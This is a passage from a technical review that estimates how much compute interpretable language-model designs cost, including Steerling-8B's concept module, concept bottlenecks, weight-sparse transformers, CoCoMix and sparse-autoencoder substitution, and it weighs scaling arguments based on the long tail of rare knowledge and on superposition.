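| 2.658 | 0.06 | 2.84 | −0.12 |
| 2.839 | below zero | 2.93 | −0.21 |

With the central estimate of the floor, Steerling-8B would beat an ordinary model of equal compute by 0.12 nats. The module adds nothing to what a model can express, so this estimate is probably too high. If it is, it can't support the limit of 0.06 nats either. With a floor of 1.950, an ordinary model would need about a quarter of Steerling-8B's compute to match it, and on the straight line it would need about a fifteenth. The available data are therefore consistent with anything from a small advantage to a large penalty.

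Pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours. Training an ordinary model as a full control would take nearly as many, because the module accounts for only about 3 percent of the operations at this size. A partial control would use about a fifth of the full run's compute. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 billion tokens, so it could train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the first 300 billion tokens and compare it with the existing checkpoint. This would provide a matched pair at more than 100 times the largest compute budget at which both kinds of diffusion model now exist.

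### A different recipe

Steerling-8B also isn't simply a larger version of the models behind the forecast. Its training differed in several ways.

| Setting | Small models | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Real web text | 547 billion tokens of real web text, 498 billion of synthetic rewrites and about 200 billion of science, maths, code and reference text, then 150 billion from a mix with more code and maths |
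| Masking rate | Uniform between 5 and 95 percent | Centred on 20 percent at first and 80 percent later, then uniform for the last 150 billion tokens |
| Dropout on the residual | 0.3 | 0.1, then 0.3 for the last 150 billion tokens |
| Tokens per training step | 524,288 | 5,242,880 in pretraining |
| Share of training with a falling learning rate | 20 percent | 11 percent |

Less than half of Steerling-8B's training text was real web text. If the team measured its loss on the same kind of held-out text as for the small models, this could explain some of the 0.11-nat gap between its loss and the forecast. The masking schedule may also have contributed, since Madsen and colleagues later concluded that it had harmed the model. With a better recipe, the loss might have been closer to the forecast or below it. Because the recipe could have affected the loss, the comparison is weak evidence about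 whether the penalty grows, and would have been even if the loss had matched the forecast more closely.

### Benchmarks against open models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025. Besides HellaSwag, the tests cover ambiguous references (WinoGrande), physical common sense (PIQA), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). All scores in the table are percentages, and the compute multiples come from the team's June announcement.

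| Model | Compute | Average | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-C | PIQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 75.9 | 64.2 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 79.2 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 70.5 |
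| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 63.7 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 81.2 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 79.1 |

The six averages have a mean of 57.8, and Steerling-8B is 6.2 percentage points, or 11 percent, below it. This is what Madsen and colleagues mean by "within approximately 10%". They add that the model outperforms those trained at comparable budgets. It does outperform LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA used about the same compute as those two and averages 10 points higher than Steerling-8B.

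The lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek also depends on one test, GSM8K. Without it, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Steerling-8B scored only 14.0 on GSM8K after its main training run. The score rose to 44.4 after the final 150 billion tokens, known as mid-training, which included about 16 billion tokens of mathematics. In a trial with a mathematics-heavy mix, 10 billion tokens raised it to 44.1. The lead therefore probably comes from the choice of training text and has little to do with the architecture.

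LLaDA is the closest match in design because it is a diffusion model of the same size. Steerling-8B scores about the same as LLaDA on HellaSwag and better on PIQA and ARC-Challenge, but LLaDA is far ahead on MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. If the concept module caused a general loss of ability, it would probably lower all seven scores to some extent, so this uneven pattern suggests that the training data matter a great deal. But LLaDA also had more compute and a different attention pattern, and comparing one pair of models can't separate these causes.

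The scores may not be comparable. Most of the other models' scores come from reports by their developers, who may have worded the questions differently or shown the models a different number of worked examples. OLMo 2's score on ARC-Challenge is almost 27 points higher than any other model's, which suggests a different test format. The table also leaves out programming, where Steerling-8B was weak. It solved 8.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval and 11.0 percent of those in MBPP, two sets of short coding tasks.

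After training to follow instructions, the model was further behind. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, which is 26 percent below the mean of 45.4 for five other instruction-tuned models. It still beat LLaMA2, at 27.9, but now trailed DeepSeek, at 37.4. The other developers used different instruction data and methods, so the larger gap can't be attributed to the concepts either.

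The benchmarks show that a concept model with 8 billion parameters can do useful work. But differences in data can easily move these scores by 10 points or more, so the results are consistent with anything from no compute penalty to a severalfold one.

### Why two scores fell during training

Steerling-8B's scores on MMLU and WinoGrande peaked near the midpoint of its main training run and then fell. MMLU lost about a quarter of its peak value and ended at 29.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. HellaSwag and PIQA stayed near their best scores. The validation loss levelled off, so it did not reflect how much MMLU had fallen.

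Madsen and colleagues blame the masking schedule, which hid more of the text as training went on. Both scores began to fall around the time the typical masking rate passed 50 percent. The timing is weak evidence, because other training settings were changing too. The team then ran a better test, continuing training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens with either uniform or heavy masking. The table gives the results in percent, along with those of a run that used only code.

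| Continued training | MMLU | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 59.6 | 14.0 |
| Mixed text, uniform masking | 41.6 | 62.8 | 32.8 |
| Mixed text, heavy masking | 28.0 | 62.8 | 35.5 |
| Code only | 30.3 | 58.3 | 8.6 |

The masking explanation fits the MMLU results well, since the score recovered with uniform masking and fell further with heavy masking. It doesn't explain the WinoGrande score, which rose by the same amount with either kind of masking. MMLU hardly improved in the code-only run, which apparently also used uniform masking, so the training text mattered too. After the full 150 billion tokens of mid-training, MMLU reached 46.4 percent and WinoGrande 64.2 percent.

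Nobody knows whether an ordinary diffusion model would have declined in the same way, because the run had no such control. The diagnosis doesn't involve the concept module, and heavy masking could plausibly harm any diffusion model. But the known and unknown concepts also became more entangled late in the run, and a control would have helped show whether that was related to the decline.

The decline also suggests that small experiments can miss problems. The two masking schedules looked nearly equal in tests at 1.5 billion parameters, and the team chose the one that later caused problems. A concept module that looks nearly harmless at 10²⁰ FLOPs could likewise have effects that appear only in a much longer run.

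### Tests by outsiders

All of the benchmark scores for Steerling-8B come from Guide Labs, which released the base model's weights in February 2026. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, looked for independent benchmarks the following month and found none. Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, then ran the model on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI work, but didn't measure its accuracy.

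The model produced 1.5 to 3 tokens per second, considerably slower than an autoregressive model of the same size. Morishige attributes this mainly to unoptimised attention code and partly to a chip that the software doesn't officially support. Steering three concepts at once added only about 0.3 seconds. Raising the weight of a concept about landlords and tenants turned general advice on renting a flat into text about evictions, but weights of 3 or more reduced the output to repeated tokens. In one example sentence, the named concepts accounted for only 7 to 18 percent of the contribution at each token, and unlabelled concepts supplied most of the rest.

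## What have other interpretable architectures cost?

Researchers have built interpretability into neural networks in several other ways, with reported penalties ranging from none to a thousandfold increase in compute. We can learn little about scaling from most of these results, because most teams tested only one model size or compared their models with ordinary ones that others had trained differently.

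### Concept bottlenecks for text

Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that their concept bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading x-rays and identifying birds. Classification suits a short list of concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) tried the same approach on text, starting from RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model. ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets, and another model scored how similar each text was to each concept. The bottleneck learned to predict these scores, and the model chose a class from the predicted scores alone.

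The table gives the accuracy of the bottleneck and of an ordinary RoBERTa-base model trained for the same task, in percent.

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 208 | 248 | 216 | 476 |
| Ordinary model | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Bottleneck, original concept scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Bottleneck, corrected concept scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

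With corrected scores, the bottleneck was within 0.6 points of the ordinary model on every dataset and slightly ahead on two. But the correction uses each text's true class. ChatGPT wrote the concepts separately for each class, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class. Only concepts from the right class keep a positive score, so a network that learns to reproduce the scores also learns the class. Without the correction, the bottleneck was 0.9 to 5 points less accurate, but some of that gap comes from poor concept labels, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the bottleneck.

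For text generation, Sun and colleagues added a concept bottleneck to Llama 3 8B. They used each dataset's classes as the concepts, 14 at most, so a parallel layer of unlabelled neurons has to carry nearly all the information the model needs to write a sentence. To keep this layer from duplicating the concepts, they trained a classifier to detect concept information in it and trained the layer to make the classifier fail.

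Sun and colleagues measured output quality by perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 4 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers normally calculate it on held-out text, but Sun and colleagues let each model write its own text and had the original Llama 3 8B score it. Dull or repetitive text can score well on such a test, and we can't convert the scores into a gap in held-out loss.

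Perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp reviews, from 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model to 13.0 for the bottleneck model. It also rose on film reviews (from 85 to 116) and AG News (from 12.5 to 18.3), but fell on DBpedia (from 41.5 to 37.6). Sun and colleagues think differences of this size hardly affect quality, since text that isn't fluent can score around 500. That may be true for readers, but a doubling of perplexity would be a huge difference if it appeared in the training loss.

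The extra classifier made the concepts much more effective. When the team turned up one DBpedia concept, 76 percent of the generated texts belonged to the intended class with the classifier, compared with 21 percent without it. Adding the classifier hardly changed perplexity there, from 35.1 to 37.6, but on film reviews perplexity rose from 59 to 116. Making a model depend more on its concepts can therefore affect perplexity very differently on different text, even at one model size.

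The generation tests used only the 8-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues also tried the classifier on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, but these pretrained models have different training data, so they don't form a scaling series.

### Protein models at four sizes

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* comes closer to a scaling test. The team trained bottleneck models with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters to fill in masked amino acids in protein sequences. Ismail, the first author, and Adebayo, a co-author, later worked together on Guide Labs' text models.

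The bottleneck predicts 718 concepts for the protein as a whole, such as its electric charge, its function and the organism it comes from. Every position in the sequence also has an unknown embedding, which a linear output layer combines with the concepts. The team considers the unknown embedding unavoidable and expects "unacceptable performance losses" without it, but doesn't report measuring those losses.

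The paper describes the bottleneck's perplexity as comparable to that of other models of similar size. The next table shows how the comparison changes with scale. It converts the perplexities to losses in nats and subtracts each other model's loss from the bottleneck's, so a positive number means the bottleneck is worse. LBSTER and ESM2 are ordinary protein models. The tagged models receive concepts as extra inputs, and one of them also learns to predict the concepts.

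| | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck's loss (nats) | 1.46 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Compared with LBSTER | −0.65 | +0.07 | | |
| Compared with ESM2 | | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Compared with the tagged model | −0.06 | +0.20 | | |
| Compared with the tagged model that predicts concepts | +0.05 | +0.16 | | |

In every row, the bottleneck model does worse relative to ESM2 as the models get larger. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the bottleneck model's loss did not improve, while ESM2's fell by 0.12 nats. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the penalty grows with scale.

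The models are poorly matched, though. Only the tagged models had the same training data as the bottleneck, and they had an unfair advantage in the test because the team gave them the true values of properties such as molecular weight. These values are calculated from the amino acid sequence, so they contain hints about the masked amino acids, and a larger model may be better at using such hints. LBSTER's change from far worse than the bottleneck to slightly better is due largely to its very poor perplexity of 8.2 at 24 million parameters. The test set also contained only antibodies, although the models had trained on all kinds of proteins.

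The bottleneck's training could explain some of the trend as well. Its output layer received the true concept values during training but uses predicted values afterwards. The team also used the same learning rate for the three larger models, and the model with 3 billion parameters has fewer layers than the one with 650 million. Any of these choices could have hurt the largest model's performance.

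The trend is still interesting because the fixed-library bias, which could hide a growing penalty in Guide Labs' results, should be almost absent here. A matrix that predicts 718 concepts from the smallest model's hidden state would have about 0.3 million parameters, roughly 1 percent of the model. Training ordinary protein models on the same data at all four sizes could have revealed a growing penalty without this bias. Without that comparison, the protein results are a reason to look for a growing penalty but don't establish one.

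The team also changed the value of a concept and checked how the generated protein changed, and found that larger protein models were no easier to control.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The designs so far add a layer of concepts to a network that otherwise stays opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network readable. In an ordinary, dense transformer, each neuron connects to every channel that carries information between layers. Gao and colleagues set nearly all of these connections to zero so that a person can trace the rest.

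They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, they then removed as much of the network as they could while still reaching a loss of 0.15. What remains is a circuit, and they measure interpretability by its number of connections. One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

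Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, by far the largest penalty of any design discussed here. In return, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

Much of the extra compute apparently goes into multiplying by zero. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros don't reduce their work. According to Gao and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its specialised matrix hardware and only about 60 trillion on everything else. A program that uses the slower hardware to skip the zeros can therefore perform only about a sixteenth as many operations per second. Training also requires multiplying some dense matrices together to decide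 which weights to keep. Better software and fewer inactive neurons could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues argue that these models can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on hardware designed for them.

Setting more of a network's weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, raises the loss but shrinks the circuits. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Each neuron then has fewer connections and less need to represent several things at once.

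This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the compute penalty shrinks. A wider network takes more compute to train, and a dense model would also have improved with that extra compute. Gao and colleagues plot loss against circuit size, not compute, and they don't break down their 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty by model size, so we can't tell whether that factor is constant.

They also found that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not improve the trade-off the way more width did. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

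They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, but they would like to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 for research. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. If the penalty stayed in the same range, a sparse equivalent would need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

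Later work supports the claim that the sparse models are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's tests, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The comparison included a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories.

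### Sparse activity and specialised experts

A milder approach limits how many neurons are active at once, without restricting the weights. Gao and colleagues cite softmax linear units, an activation function that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to do this. Mixture-of-experts models already have some of this sparsity because they send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts.

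*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, which has eight experts and uses two for each token. The two versions have 180 million and 555 million active parameters. The researchers trained each on web text for 100,000 steps, or about 33 billion tokens at the stated batch size. To measure interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write and score explanations of the model's units.

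MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2, a dense model, but slightly worse than Switch Transformer, a standard mixture-of-experts model. Switch Transformer is the fairer comparison, because any mixture of experts would have the advantage over GPT-2, so MoE-X has a small penalty. The larger MoE-X was also more interpretable than the smaller one, which is promising, but the two sizes differ by less than a factor of four, so they are weak evidence of what would happen at a thousand times the compute.

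### Concepts as a training aid

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) reports that concept prediction can even help. Its training method, CoCoMix, was developed at Meta and takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. At each position in the text, the method picks out the autoencoder features that most influenced GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The new model learns to predict which features these are. It then compresses its predictions into a single vector and inserts it into the sequence of hidden states, next to the token's own hidden state.

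The table gives perplexities on OpenWebText after training on 20 billion tokens. The ordinary models are slightly wider so that both kinds have the same number of active parameters. The gain in nats is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

| Parameters | Ordinary model | CoCoMix | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | 25.3 | 24.7 | 0.024 |
| 386M | 16.3 | 15.9 | 0.025 |
| 1.38B | 14.3 | 13.9 | 0.028 |

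The gain is small and about the same at all three sizes, and rounding in the perplexities could explain the differences between sizes. In a longer run of 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model matched the ordinary model's performance with 21.5 percent fewer tokens.

CoCoMix can use more compute than ordinary training even though it needs 21.5 percent fewer tokens. Each inserted vector adds a position, so every layer after the insertion has to process a sequence twice as long. The token saving reduces total compute only if the compute per token rises by less than about 27 percent. It rises by more than that if more than roughly a quarter of the layers come after the insertion, even before counting the compute needed to run GPT-2 and its autoencoder to produce the labels. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes more FLOPs than ordinary training.

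A better-controlled test with the smallest model compared CoCoMix with pause tokens, which insert a learned vector with no concept information at the same place and lengthen the sequence just as much. CoCoMix did better, so the concepts seem to contribute something beyond the additional computation. The benefit might come from GPT-2, whose knowledge reaches the new model through the labels, although using GPT-2's predictions directly, the standard way to train one model on another's output, produced smaller gains.

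These results are relevant to the unexplained part of Guide Labs' gap. When Tack and colleagues added only the concept-prediction loss, without inserting any vectors, perplexity fell modestly. Training a model to predict concepts therefore doesn't have to make it worse at predicting text.

Unlike Atlas, CoCoMix labels each token separately and chooses the labels for their influence on the next token, so predicting them is close to the model's main task. CoCoMix also puts almost no restriction on the model, because the ordinary hidden states remain in the sequence. The model can ignore any concept it doesn't need, and 5.8 percent of the concepts ended up with weights close to zero. The concepts are autoencoder features, which have no names until somebody works out what they represent.

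### Replacing a model's activations with a reconstruction

Researchers can also measure how much of a trained model a post-hoc explanation captures. They run the hidden state at one layer through a sparse autoencoder and pass the reconstruction to the rest of the network. If the explanation were complete, the predictions would stay the same. Any rise in loss shows how much worse the model predicts when it relies only on the explained part.

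In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. This raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of its compute.

By a more common measure, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance. This measure compares the rise in loss from using the autoencoder's reconstruction with the rise from setting the hidden state to zero. Zeroing the hidden state ruins the predictions, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The compute figure is more informative, although it shows only how little compute an ordinary model would need to reach an equally high loss.

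*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives newer figures for nine open models. The reconstruction raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, with no clear trend by model size. The increase was about 0.08 nats for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B. Part of the increase can come from a single direction in which a few activations are extremely large. Restoring that direction cut the added loss by 44 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by 11 percent or less in the other eight models.

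Four of the nine models belong to the Pythia family. For these, the last column of the table gives a rough estimate of effective compute as a share of actual training compute, based on the size at which an ordinary Pythia model would have the same raised loss. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same amount of text, so training compute is approximately proportional to the number of parameters. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how loss changes between the available sizes.

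| Model | Original loss (nats) | Added loss | Share of compute kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.16 | 64 to 80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.11 | 46 to 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.24 | just under 20% |

The largest model's loss with the reconstruction is 3.20 nats, slightly worse than the 3.19 of the ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters. The reconstruction added 0.18 nats to the loss of Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the family, but there is no smaller model to compare it with. The added loss fell by a third from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the share of compute kept probably did not rise, because the same difference in loss corresponds to more compute in a larger model.

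The added loss depends not only on model size but also on the size of each autoencoder, how well it was trained and which layer it replaces. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of model size, so GPT-4's 10 percent can't be treated as the next point in this series.

Gao and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. They trained autoencoders with 32 active features each on a series of models that share GPT-4's design. Larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly in those models. An autoencoder of fixed size would therefore explain less of a model as the model grew. The same could happen to a fixed concept library if the model had no other channel for information.

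Their fitted formula for GPT-4 also has an error floor. It implies that even with an unlimited number of features, about 20 percent of the variation in the hidden state would remain unexplained with 32 active features, and about 18 percent with 128. They found that the added loss follows a power law in the reconstruction error, so an error that never reaches zero would leave a constant offset in loss.

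The floor comes from a long extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues were at first unsure whether one should exist. GPT-4 also could not adapt to the autoencoder, which was built after GPT-4 had finished training. A model trained from the start with only sparse features available might learn to represent more of the useful information in them. The substitution experiments therefore probably overstate the loss from building such a constraint into a model, but they make it more plausible that a model forced to rely entirely on its concepts could have a higher irreducible loss.

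### The designs compared

Only Guide Labs, the protein team, and Tack and colleagues trained their own designs at three or more sizes and reported loss or perplexity alongside that of other models. Their three results all disagree with one another.

| Design | Scales tested | Measured cost | Trend with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide Labs' concept module | Backbones of 9M to 5.7B parameters | Roughly 0.2 to 0.6 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Gap shrinks, perhaps because of the fixed library |
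| Concept bottleneck for text classification | RoBERTa-base, with further tests on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B | From 0.6 points less accurate to 0.3 points more, with corrected labels | No scaling series |
| Concept bottleneck for text generation | Llama 3 8B | Perplexity of generated text from 9% lower to 97% higher | Not measured |
| Concept bottleneck for proteins | 24M, 150M, 650M and 3B parameters | From 0.06 nats better to 0.20 worse than models with the same training data | Gets worse, but the comparisons are poorly matched |
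| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Wider models have lower loss and smaller circuits; change in the compute factor unknown |
| MoE-X | 180M and 555M active parameters | Slightly worse than Switch Transformer | Interpretability improves; two sizes are too few for a trend in cost |
| CoCoMix | 69M, 386M and 1.38B parameters | Gain of 0.02 to 0.03 nats for the same tokens, but with more compute | Gain roughly constant in nats |
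| Autoencoder reconstruction in a trained model | GPT-4 and nine models of 70M to 9B parameters | 90% of the compute for GPT-4; 0.08 to 0.24 nats for the others | No clear trend in nats; the largest Pythia model loses the most compute |

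## Which arguments predict a growing penalty, and which a fixed one?

The experiments so far cover too little compute to settle how the penalty changes with scale. In theory, the answer depends on the model's design. A strict bottleneck sends every prediction through its concepts, while a leaky one, such as Guide Labs' module, lets information go around them.

### The long tail of rare knowledge

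Even a long list of concepts covers mostly common things. If large models improve mainly by learning ever rarer things, a fixed list will cover less and less of what they learn. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expresses the premise about rare things mathematically to explain scaling laws, but does not discuss concept libraries.

They suppose that a model's abilities come in separate units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model with the first n quanta has a reducible loss of

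L − L_inf ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, which gives an ordinary scaling law.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 puzzles of different frequencies. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real text is weaker. The team grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters of a small Pythia model affected their prediction, and many of the groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. Group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but hardly tests it. They say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

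Suppose a strict bottleneck lets a model use only the K most common quanta. This restriction doesn't raise the loss while the model is too small to have learned all K. Once an ordinary model has learned more than K, the restricted model does worse because it can't use the additional ones. The long-tail argument therefore predicts that the bottleneck raises the irreducible loss by an amount proportional to K^(−α), but doesn't reduce the scaling exponent. As the models grow, the gap in nats approaches a constant that extra compute can't remove.

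The next table shows how much of the loss would be impossible to remove, according to the formula. The percentages are shares of the whole reducible loss, which is the difference in loss between a model that has learned nothing and one that has learned everything. The list of 33,732 concepts matches the Atlas library, and the list of 134,928 adds the unknown concepts.

| α | Where it comes from | 33,732 quanta | 134,928 quanta | 1 million quanta |
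|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | Loss of six Pythia models | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.24 | Sizes of the token groups | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.35 | Chinchilla, with a floor | 2% | 1% | 0.7% |

Halving the unreachable share would take a list about 4,200 times as long if the exponent is 0.083, but only about 7 times as long if it is 0.35. The smaller exponent is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found using a formula without a floor. The quantization formula includes a floor, so the larger exponent is probably the better choice, and it makes the problem look much milder. But even an unreachable share of 2 percent could matter. If a model that has learned nothing guesses evenly among Guide Labs' 100,281 tokens, the whole reducible loss is nearly 10 nats, and 2 percent of that is about 0.2 nats.

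Concepts differ from quanta, however. Atlas consists mostly of topics, so it leaves out many common skills, such as closing a bracket or making a verb agree with its subject. A strict bottleneck built from Atlas would lose these skills, which are far more common than those in the tail. But a model can combine concepts. If it had no concept for the taxation of beekeepers, it could activate its concepts for tax law and beekeeping. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on several quanta.

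How much a list of concepts can express through combinations depends on how closely the activations have to match their labels. A network that can set the activations freely could encode almost anything in them, which would keep the loss low through concept leakage.

The long-tail argument does not imply a higher loss floor in Guide Labs' design, because the unknown concepts and the residual can represent whatever the library omits. It is less clear how well the unknown concepts do this. Five unknown concepts per known one worked no better than three, but the residual was available in both cases. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on at most 30 billion tokens may also have learned too few rare things to need the extra concepts.

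### Superposition

The hidden state of a language model has a few thousand dimensions, but the model needs to represent tens of thousands of tokens and many more abstract ideas. It can do this by giving each one its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, more overlap makes it harder to trace what happens inside a model. If overlap is also why models scale well, an interpretable design that prevents it might scale worse.

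In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a toy model to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then restore the list. Each feature is active with its own probability. They made superposition weak or strong by changing how training adjusts the length of the feature vectors.

With weak superposition, the model stores the most common features and leaves out the rest, so its loss depends on how often the missing features occur. With strong superposition, it stores all of them, and the loss comes from overlap between their vectors. For example, if only "bridge" is active, the restored value for "river" won't be exactly zero unless the two vectors are at right angles. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves overlaps of about 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. The error depends on the square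 of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m.

The difference is large when feature frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, as word frequencies roughly are. With 100,000 features, the paper's formulas imply that doubling m from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the loss by 15 percent if the model stored only the m most common features, and by half with strong superposition.

Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token vectors in the output layer shrank roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91). For Chinchilla, they inferred m^(−0.88). This agreement is impressive for such a simple theory, but other causes could produce similar exponents. The toy model has no transformer layers, and they acknowledge that they haven't solved it rigorously.

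They suggest that encouraging superposition could help smaller models match larger ones. They did not train an interpretable language model, so the prediction that preventing superposition would harm scaling rests mainly on the toy model.

Madsen and colleagues' concept module gives every concept its own embedding, so nobody has to search for the directions after training. In that sense it "sidesteps superposition by construction", as they write, but the embeddings still have to overlap. According to the formula that Liu and colleagues use for the smallest possible overlap, among 33,732 vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.015. For the 101,196 unknown embeddings, which share only 256 dimensions, the figure is 0.062.

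The module also leaves the rest of the model's superposition alone. It acts on the last hidden state, after all the transformer layers, and doesn't change the output layer, where Liu and colleagues measured overlap. Their theory therefore gives little reason to expect the module to change the scaling exponent.

Overlap among the known embeddings may help explain why the module's penalty appears to shrink. The smallest possible squared overlap falls about 13-fold from the narrowest to the widest backbone in the scaling experiments. If overlap makes concepts hard to tell apart in small models, they should be easier to tell apart in wider ones. Madsen and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.

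The superposition argument applies better to weight-sparse transformers, because they discourage overlap between features throughout the network. But it isn't known whether their compute penalty grows with size.

A sceptic can't simply combine the superposition and long-tail arguments, because their premises conflict. According to the quantization model, a language model's remaining loss comes from rare things it hasn't learned. Under strong superposition, the language model represents even the rare things, and the remaining loss comes from interference between representations. Liu and colleagues place the quantization model in the weak superposition regime and conclude that real language models are in the strong one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, also notes that if frequencies fall exactly as 1/rank, the quantization model predicts no improvement with model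 size, which is clearly wrong.

### Do architectures change the exponent?

One argument for a fixed penalty is that new architectures have often shifted the scaling curve without changing its slope. Hestness and colleagues (2017) reported this pattern in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, and Liu and Gore take a similar view in their 2026 paper on universality. On this evidence, a concept module would multiply the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor.

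The superposition theory may explain why exponents are so stable. If the exponent comes from the geometry of overlapping vectors, every architecture that packs its features this way should have about the same exponent. In the toy model, increasing the number of features active at once raised the loss proportionally without changing the exponent, but changing the degree of superposition did change it. The theory therefore predicts a scaling penalty for designs that prevent superposition and a constant factor for designs that keep it.

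Exponents can differ between architectures, however. Gundlach and colleagues measured a smaller exponent for LSTMs than for transformers, and Tay and colleagues found that the ranking of architectures changed with scale. A constant compute factor alone can't change the ranking, so the architectures must also differ in their exponents, their loss floors or an overhead that shrinks with scale, or the training settings must have suited one of them better at some sizes.

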